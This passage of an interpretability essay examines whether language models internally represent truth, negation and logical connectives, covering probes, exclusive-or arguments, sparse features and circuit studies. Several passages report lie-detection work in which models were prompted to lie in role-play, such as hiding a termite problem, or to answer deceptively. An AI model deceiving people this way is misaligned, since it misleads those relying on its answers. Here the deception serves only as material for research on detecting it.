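| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | false |

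In every row, $\tau p$ is the truth value of P. If we call this value $q$, the formula becomes $\mu + \tau\,t_G + q\,t_P$, so $t_G$ represents the truth of the whole statement and $t_P$ represents the truth of the part that "not" applies to. On statements like these, $t_P$ is hard to distinguish from Marks and Tegmark's "close association".

This accounts for the early failures. In affirmative statements $\tau$ and $q$ are equal, so a probe trained only on those will learn roughly the sum $t_G + t_P$. In negated statements $q = -\tau$, and the same probe reads

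$$\tau\,(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \tau\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right).$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If the lengths are equal, it performs at chance, and if $t_G$ is longer, it labels both correctly.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found much the same sequence when they trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. A probe trained on affirmative city statements misclassified almost every negated statement in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, the two directions each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, $t_G$ accounted for the larger share, and the affirmative probe began to work on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12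 of the closely related LLaMA3-8B, so their two directions may describe a stage at which the model has computed whether P is true but has only partly taken "not" into account.

### How well the general direction works

Bürger and colleagues used six sets of statements: locations of cities, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, classes of animals, home countries of inventors, and scientific facts. The sets range from 164 to 1,496 statements, and each has a version with "not" inserted. The direction $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect reversal. When they learned the directions from five topics and tested them on the sixth, the AUROC for $t_G$ was close to 1 for both polarities, while the AUROC for $t_P$ was close to 1 on affirmative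 statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

Using $t_G$ as a classifier required a separate direction for polarity, because affirmative and negated statements needed slightly different cutoffs. The resulting classifier was right 93.9% of the time on unseen topics. Ordinary logistic regression, trained on both polarities, did about as well (94.6%), so the main fix for the original failure was to include negated statements in the training data. On replies that the model wrote while playing roles, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, the two-direction method correctly classified 93.8% of the clear lies and clear truths, against 79% for logistic regression.

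Similar pairs of directions appeared in four other instruction-trained models, up to Gemma-2-27B, and in the LLaMA3-8B base model. These directions are a small part of what the activations contain. The two main components account for only about 10% of the raw variance, but more than 60% after averaging removes everything unrelated to truth.

### Truth as an exclusive-or

Since $\tau p = q$ and $p^2 = 1$, it follows that

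$$\tau = p\,q.$$

A statement is true if exactly one of two things holds: it contains a negation, or P is true. Logicians call this an exclusive-or, or XOR. No weighted sum of $p$ and $q$ can compute it. Suppose that a score $\alpha p + \beta q + c$ were positive for every true statement and negative for every false one. The four cases would require:

- $\alpha + \beta + c > 0$ for "Paris is in France"
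- $-\alpha - \beta + c > 0$ for "Paris is not in Japan"
- $\alpha - \beta + c < 0$ for "Paris is in Japan"
- $-\alpha + \beta + c < 0$ for "Paris is not in France"

Adding the top two inequalities gives $c > 0$, and adding the bottom two gives $c < 0$. A linear readout can therefore get at most three of the four cases right.

So if one linear probe can read $\tau$ from a model's activations for both polarities, something nonlinear has already combined the negation with the truth of P. The step itself can be small. Two ReLU neurons in an MLP would be enough, because for values of ±1

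$$pq = \mathrm{ReLU}(p+q) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-p-q) - 1.$$

The same calculation would work for statements about cities, anteaters and chemical symbols. $t_G$ is therefore the closest thing researchers have found in language models to the output of logical negation (¬). In principle the calculation also works when a statement is negated twice, since the second negation would multiply by −1 again, but none of Bürger and colleagues' datasets contains a double negation.

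A probe trained and tested only on negated statements provides much weaker evidence. Within that group, truth is the opposite of $q$, so the probe can succeed by reading $q$ and inverting it, even if the model has never combined $q$ with polarity.

In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes decoded the truth of every negated statement from the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. The models themselves answered poorly. Both nearly always answered "False", and Apertus leaned towards "True" more for the false statements than for the true ones. In both models, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements got the negated ones backwards, which suggests that the direction it found encoded whether the city and country in a statement belong together. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the models' answers. The base models may have represented the truth of negated statements but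 did not use it when answering. Alternatively, they may have mostly represented $q$, the truth of the statement without "not", and learned to combine it with "not" during fine-tuning. Training a single probe on both affirmative and negated statements would help to decide between these readings.

### Exclusive-ors that a model has no use for

One objection is that models may represent the exclusive-or of almost any two features. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, set out to refute a suggestion by Rohin Shah to this effect, but ended up supporting it. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of affirmative and negated city statements and trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B. One probe was trained to detect whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" was true. The model has no obvious reason to compute this, yet the probe was almost perfectly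 accurate. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than the 75% accuracy possible without an exclusive-or, so the effect depends on what the model has learned.

If a model computes the exclusive-or of every pair of features, finding $t_G$ is less impressive, because it would be one of many such features. If the model did this for combinations of any size, 20 features would give over a million.

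One commenter on the post tried a similar experiment with product reviews on another model and got at most 75% accuracy, but warned that the results were early. In the tiny Pythia-70M, probes beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. Another commenter noticed that some probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%. Marks traced this to a dependence between his training and test statements, and a rerun on 10,000 new examples avoided the problem.

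The commenters also proposed explanations that don't assume the model has a use for a million exclusive-ors. One is interference. If a model computes feature A slightly differently when B is also present, perhaps because both rely on some of the same attention heads, a probe can detect the small difference. Such by-products should be weak, and the Alice one was. It appeared only around the seventh to tenth principal components of the activations, whereas "contains not" was the first.

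A second reply suggested that a model could have learned to routinely compute the exclusive-or with "contains not" in particular, because it might need this to capture the effect of "not". Marks agreed that this was a sensible hypothesis.

His own results give it some support. A truth probe trained only on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements transferred much less well to negated ones. If all exclusive-ors were equally prominent, switching from Alice to Bob should have hurt the probe about as much. Truth and polarity are evidently more entangled than truth and a speaker's name, which is what we would expect if the model uses "not" to work out whether a statement is true. But the prominence of an exclusive-or doesn't prove that the model uses it, and showing that would require intervening on the model.

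### Other statements, other prompts

Bürger and colleagues found that $t_G$ also separates true from false statements when they are in German or joined by "and" or "or", even though its training data included no such statements. Adding these statements to the analysis didn't reveal a third important direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports similar transfer to conjunctions and disjunctions, with better results in more capable models. Its probes for Mistral-7B generalised across negation on four topics but barely on assorted facts. The probes in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) also kept some of their accuracy on new logical combinations.

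Success with "and" and "or" is weaker evidence than success with "not", because a probe can add up the truth values of the two parts and apply a cutoff, high for "and" and low for "or", without a step like the exclusive-or. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer broke down on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, where a higher total doesn't always make the statement more likely to be true. Probes trained on a two-city version scored an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city statements, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82.

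The truth direction also changes with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the new truth direction was almost perpendicular to the old one in some layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that general truth directions coexist with domain-specific ones. In its experiments, general directions could detect truth across domains, but domain-specific ones were better for steering. A direction that detects truth across domains may therefore be partly a sum of narrower directions that causally affect the model's output.

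### Looking for the truth direction in a dictionary

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took $t_G$ from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and looked for it in a published dictionary of 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each decoder direction aligned with $t_G$, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. That is about 20 times as many as chance would produce, but the other 88 features most aligned with $t_G$ were not among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive.

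They then removed features, or the whole direction, and counted how often the answer changed:

| Removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole direction $t_G$ | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with $t_G$ | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

A small set of sparse features can thus do about as much as the full direction. Tiwari and colleagues found no single feature for truth, but they searched only one layer of one model. They looked only for $t_G$, so it remains unknown whether the dictionary separates the truth of P from the truth of "not P".

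Removing the features also didn't act like negation, which would turn "True" into "False" and "False" into "True" equally readily. In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. Every prompt in this experiment told the model to answer deceptively, which adds a reversal to any "not" in the statement and makes the result harder to apply to ordinary negation.

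*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) describes the more direct approach of training a truth classifier on the feature activations, with a penalty that keeps the number of features small. The training prompts all have the form "The correct answer is *a*", so $\tau$ and $q$ are always equal, and the classifier could mix the two directions as the first truth probes did.

A stronger test would check whether the features that flip polarity in translation also change the model's representation of truth. If a model computes $\tau = pq$, then adding a negation feature while it reads "Paris is in France" should move the later activation along $t_G$ from true to false, and adding the same feature for "Paris is in Japan" should move it from false to true. A feature that only makes statements seem more negative would move both activations in the same direction.

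### Which proposition is false?

The values of $\tau$, $p$ and $q$ are +1, −1 and −1 at the end of both "The city of Paris is not in Japan" and "The giant anteater is not a fish". From these three numbers alone, one can tell that the sentence correctly denies something, but not whether it is about Paris or anteaters. That information has to come from the rest of the activation, which has all the binding difficulties of a simple sum of features.

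A single truth value is even less informative about a sentence with two clauses. When "The door is open and the window is not" is false, we cannot tell from $t_G$ which clause is false.

Truth also differs from what a text asserts. A model that reads "The soup is not hot" in a story can represent the denial without any information about the soup, so $\tau$ may have no clear value even though the polarity does. Earlier sentences can supply some facts, and Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and colleagues in which a premise changed a probe's output on the statement that followed. But when the model has no information about whether P is true, a truth direction can't show that the text has denied P.

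## Conditionals, conjunctions and quantifiers

"Not" applies to a single statement, which makes it the simplest logical word to look for inside a model. "And", "or" and "if" each join two statements. Two statements can be true or false in four combinations, and a connective can make each combination true or false, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible connectives, compared with four for a single statement. Here are four of the sixteen:

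| A | B | A and B | A or B | If A then B | If B then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | true | true |

Swapping A and B changes the meaning of "if A, B", but not of "A and B" or "A or B". For example, "If the soup is hot, the cook is happy" doesn't imply "If the cook is happy, the soup is hot". A model that simply added up its vectors for the parts would represent both sentences as $v_{if} + v_A + v_B$, losing the difference in meaning. The same sum would do no harm for "and".

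Working out whether a conditional is true is actually easier than the exclusive-or that negation requires. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, "if A then B" is true exactly when

$$b - a + 0.5 > 0.$$

A weighted sum is enough for a conditional, as it was for truth probes on "and" and "or". The condition must get the negative weight, though, and the model has to track which clause is the condition, which is the hard part. Features like those of Zhang and McCoy, which each stand for one word in one role, could do this if "condition" were one of the roles.

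*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways in which everyday "if" also differs from the truth table. People often strengthen "if" to "if and only if", so "If you wash the car, I'll pay you" suggests that I won't pay you if you don't. In "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry. The two sentences support different conclusions, so a feature that is equally active on both probably responds to the word "if" or the conditional construction.

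Quantifiers such as "every", "some" and "few" relate two sets. "Every cook is happy" means that the set of cooks is inside the set of happy people. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) interprets "few cooks are happy" to mean that the number of happy cooks is below some small number that depends on the context. In logical notation, quantifiers also bind variables. "Every cook is happy" becomes $\forall x\,(Cook(x) \to Happy(x))$, where both occurrences of $x$ must stand for the same person. The arrow is the "if" from the table, so order matters for "every" too. Every cook could be a painter without every painter being a cook.

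"Not every cook is happy" and "Some cooks are not happy" are true in exactly the same circumstances:

$$\neg\forall x\,(Cook(x) \to Happy(x)) \;\equiv\; \exists x\,(Cook(x) \wedge \neg Happy(x)).$$

"Not every A is B" and "some A is not B" are logically equivalent. In a dictionary of word features, the features for "not" and "every" would activate on the first sentence, and those for "some" and "not" on the second. A feature for what the sentences imply should have the same activation on both.

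### What dictionaries are known to contain

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, searched for features matching 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. They used dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Several English items on their list are close to logical operators:

| Phenomenon | Definition in the study | What a matching feature would track |
|---|---|---|
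| First conditional | "if" with a present-tense verb, followed by "will" | the construction |
| Universal quantifiers | words like "all" and "every" | the word |
| Existential quantifiers | words like "some" and "any" | the word |
| Coordination | joining equal grammatical elements | the construction |

"Or", "few" and "unless" have no entry of their own. Nor does "not", although negative prefixes do.

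For each phenomenon, the researchers collected 50 sentences that contained it and edited each one to remove it. They then calculated two probabilities for every feature. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is how often the feature is on in the original sentence, among pairs where it is off in the edited one. The probability of necessity, PN, is how often it is off in the edited sentence, among pairs where it is on in the original. The overall score is

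$$\frac{2 \cdot PS \cdot PN}{PS + PN},$$

which is low if either probability is low. In the four layers they report, English features averaged 0.82 for syntax and 0.78 for semantics. These averages cover many phenomena, and the study gives no separate scores for conditionals or quantifiers. GPT-4o made the final selection from the ten best features for each phenomenon. Linguists who reviewed a sample of such judgements agreed with 279 out of 290.

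The design of the sentence pairs limits what this search could find. The edited sentence is supposed to stay true in the same circumstances as the original. That works well for a suffix, where "solidify their position" becomes "make their position solid". But suppose "If it rains, we will eat inside" becomes "In the event of rain, we will eat inside". A feature for the conditional meaning should be on in both sentences and so score poorly, while a feature for the wording would score well. The actual pairs may be looser, because the instructions to annotators ask only for the smallest possible change in meaning. If deleting "every" changes what a sentence claims, a high score could reflect either the word or its meaning.

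In one of their control experiments, a feature for contrast, the relation that "but" expresses, was active on 76 of 80 contrastive sentences and on none of the 80 conditional or 80 "parallel" ones. If the parallel sentences are ones joined by words like "and", this feature does not track logical conjunction. "The soup is hot but salty" and "The soup is hot and salty" are true in the same circumstances, so a feature for conjunction should be active on both.

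Jing and colleagues did not steer any of the features in the table. They report interventions on past tense, linking verbs, causality, simile and politeness, of which causality is closest to "if". When they set the activation of causality features to 10, GPT-4o judged causal language to be more prominent in 32% of outputs, compared with 20% for random features. When they set it to zero, GPT-4o judged causal language to be less prominent in 40% of outputs, compared with 36% for random features. With 50 trials per feature, differences this small could be noise. "Because" also differs logically from "if". "The cook is happy because the soup is hot" asserts both clauses, whereas the same sentence with "if" asserts neither. The judge also did not assess what the model would conclude from causal language.

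A few searches of the research literature found no study that steers or ablates a sparse feature for "if", "all", "some", "few" or "unless" and then tests the model's inferences, though they may have missed one. Three public collections of feature dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, may well include features for these words, but this hasn't been checked. Checking would mean going through their entries and testing the candidates.

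Labels alone would not be enough, because a feature for cue words can be mistaken for a feature for reasoning, as Ma and colleagues found. The tokens that a feature promotes may not help either. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a feature can have a coherent effect on the output without promoting the same tokens each time. We should expect this of an operator. A feature that functioned as "if" would promote "the cook is happy" in one context and "send it back" in another, so its top tokens under the logit lens might look meaningless. To recognise it, researchers would have to repeat the same intervention in many contexts and compare the effects.

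### Circuits for logical rules

Some studies look for the computation directly, without a dictionary. *Test, then Route* (2026) examines rules that a prompt states explicitly, with an answer for each case. An invented example is "If the word is an animal, answer *red*; otherwise answer *blue*." The model has to test the condition and then route the right answer to the output.

To separate these steps, the study copied activations from prompts in which the condition and the answer imply different colours under the rule above. Suppose the model is reading that rule with the word "chair", so it would answer "blue". The copied activations come from a prompt with the word "dog" and the two colours in the rule exchanged, so the answer there is also "blue". If these activations encode that the condition holds, the model should switch to "red", but if they encode the answer, it should stay with "blue".

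The middle layers tested the condition in all six languages studied, which use four scripts. The probes found no separable part of the activation space for the routing step that could be transferred between prompts. If that holds more generally, a dictionary could contain a feature for "the condition holds" but none that does what "if" does.

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) covered 11 rules of propositional logic. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", and the model has to answer immediately. They changed one fact so that the answer flipped, then copied activations from the original run into the altered one. In Qwen3-8B, this restored the original answer mainly at three places: the truth values in the facts in early layers, the end of the logical expression in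 middle layers, and the end of the question in late layers. Copying activations at the operator had almost no effect.

This doesn't mean that the operator is unimportant, because both prompts contain the same operator and copying its vector can only transfer information about the facts. To locate "or", one would keep the facts the same and replace "or" with "and" in one prompt. When A is true and B is false, (¬A or ¬B) is true but (¬A and ¬B) is false, so any activation that restores the answer must carry information about the connective. Chen and colleagues did not use such pairs of prompts.

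Their results are more informative about the operands. On harder problems, the tokens that state the facts tended to keep influencing the answer into the late layers. The correlation between a rule's difficulty and this late influence averaged 0.45. The models seem to return to the individual facts rather than rely entirely on one summary vector, which would make it easier to keep A and B separate.

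The evidence is best for the two Qwen models. The analysis includes only pairs where the model answered both versions correctly. Random guessing would achieve this 25% of the time, and the rate was only 35–40% for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so many of their pairs could be lucky guesses. Ablating the attention heads that appeared to perform the computation also gave clear results only in the Qwen models. In Mistral, ablating random heads did serious damage too.

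An earlier study, *A Implies B* (2024), searched models with up to 27 billion parameters for circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task. According to Chen and colleagues, it found separate groups of attention heads for locating the relevant rule, moving information, processing it and selecting the answer. They also describe *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), which divides reasoning about syllogisms into retrieving the premises and assembling the conclusion. Both descriptions explain how information reaches the answer, but neither establishes that the model has a reusable representation of "implies" or "all".

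### Learning a rule from examples

A model that can learn a new concept built from "and", "or" and "not" might be assembling it from internal versions of these operators. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tested this ability with an experiment designed for people. The model sees descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", and must work out which objects are "wudsy". The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both", which needs only connectives, or "the only medium-sized object in its set", which needs quantifiers.

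The language models fitted human behaviour at least as well as the best previous models, which have logical operators built in. But the two kinds of model made different predictions about which rules people infer, so the language models are probably not just reproducing that logic. Loo and colleagues point out that a network could learn operators that perform only part of the function of the classical ones, or that work only for some kinds of content. Success on the task therefore can't show that a model contains a general "or".

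*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a related study from Brown University, intervened on a small Llama 3.1 model. The model labelled an object and then stated the rule it had used. If the label and the stated rule came from one internal representation of the rule, changing that representation should change both. The study copied activations between runs with correct and reversed labels, for the rules "not a circle" and "blue or a circle". Many of these interventions changed the label, but none changed the stated rule.

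By contrast, changing the label after the model had written it altered the stated rule about 90% of the time. The model seems to have come up with a rule to fit its answer. These results are preliminary. The copying experiment had a single run for each rule, and small models struggled to label objects and state rules at the same time. A larger model might well use one representation for both.

The study also planned to test how a model represents "yellow or a circle, but not both". It might treat this exclusive-or as a single operation, or build it from simpler ones:

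$$(A \vee B) \wedge \neg(A \wedge B).$$

This would have been direct evidence about whether operators combine inside a model, but the write-up contains no results for it.

### When "some" means "not all"

Logically, "Some boys play" is true even if all of them do. Listeners usually infer that not all do, because a speaker who knew they all played would have said so. Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature. "Or" has one too, since "soup or salad" usually suggests "but not both".

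Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, asked models whether they would conclude from "Some boys play" that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". They varied how much each model reasoned before answering, without changing its weights. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that accept this implicature, from the least reasoning to the most. One version of the task is a yes/no question about what the speaker believes, and the other is a three-option question about whether the implicature follows from the sentence.

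| Model | "Some", yes/no | "Some", three options | "Or", yes/no | "Or", three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −34.0 | −36.4 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −38.0 | −46.5 | −19.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −1.1 | −24.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −6.2 | −18.8 | −11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | −5.1 | +10.6 | −15.6 |

Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. Four became less literal, and DeepSeek-V4 accepted the implicature of "some" more often when it reasoned. The effect also depends heavily on the question. It nearly disappears for gpt-oss-20b when there are three options, and it reverses for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

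The effect reverses as reasoning gets longer. Compared with no reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted the implicature of "some" 37.2 points more often when Kou and colleagues stopped it after 128 tokens of reasoning, but 21.8 points less often after 1,024 tokens. The same weights can therefore produce either reading of the same sentence, "not all" or "perhaps all", and both are legitimate. We can't predict which conclusion the model will reach from a feature that is active on "some" in the prompt, so any test of quantifier features has to specify how much the model reasons.

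*Quantification and object perception* cites some studies that found problems with how models handle quantifiers, in both text and images, and others that found models using them much as people do. Performance on conditionals depends heavily on the model and the test conditions. The best models made no errors on Bao and colleagues' explicit "if" rules, while the smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested, which had to answer immediately, scored between 60% and 87%.

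### A test for "if"

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives three conditions for claiming that a model represents something. The activations must contain information about it, removing that information must make the model worse at a relevant task, and correcting the information must make the model better at the task. An experiment on "if" could test all three conditions, as long as it measures inferences and not just wording.

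The search for a conditional feature could start from pairs like "If the lamp is lit, the door is locked" and "The lamp is lit and the door is locked". Other sentences would help distinguish a feature for conditionals from one for the word "if". "She asked if the lamp was lit" uses "if" to introduce an indirect question, while "Should the lamp be lit, the door is locked" expresses a conditional through word order. "The door is locked unless the lamp is lit" means that the door is locked if the lamp is not lit, so a conditional feature and a negation feature should both be active.

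Next come invented words, which keep the model from relying on familiar associations, as in "If the florn is brask, the teck is dovid". Let A be "the florn is brask" and B "the teck is dovid". Exchanging them and adding one further fact gives a different pattern of correct answers for each connective:

| Further fact | If A then B | If B then A | A if and only if B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
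| A is true | B is true | can't tell | B is true | can't tell |
| A is false | can't tell | B is false | B is false | B is true |
| B is true | can't tell | A is true | A is true | can't tell |
| B is false | A is false | can't tell | A is false | A is true |

The model should answer these questions correctly before anyone intervenes. Otherwise, there is little point in looking for the feature responsible. A model that treats "if" as "if and only if" may only be following common usage. Adding a sentence such as "The teck can also be dovid for other reasons" should rule out that reading of "If A then B".

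For the steering test, give the model two plain statements, "The florn is brask. The teck is dovid." Then add the candidate feature's direction to the tokens of the first statement only. The model should stop treating either statement as established and answer according to the column for "If A then B". Adding the same direction to the second statement instead should produce the answers for "If B then A". A feature that only registers the presence of a conditional would give the same answers wherever we added it. (This assumes that the feature is normally active on the condition. If it is active only on the word "if", the experiment would need a placeholder word before each statement to steer instead.)

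Ablating the feature in real conditionals should damage these answers while leaving answers about "and" and "or" mostly intact. Random directions of the same length would show how much of the damage comes from the disturbance alone. Steering with the averaged difference between conditional and unconditional sentences would also be a useful test. If that direction passed and no single feature did, the problem would probably be the dictionary. If both failed, it would be more likely that the model has no single direction for "if", as the routing result in *Test, then Route* suggests.

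This design would need only small changes to test "every". The exchange would compare "Every florn is a teck" with "Every teck is a florn". If we tell the model that the first sentence is false, it should infer that some florns are not tecks. Steering that turns "Some florns are tecks" into "Every florn is a teck" should make it reject that conclusion.
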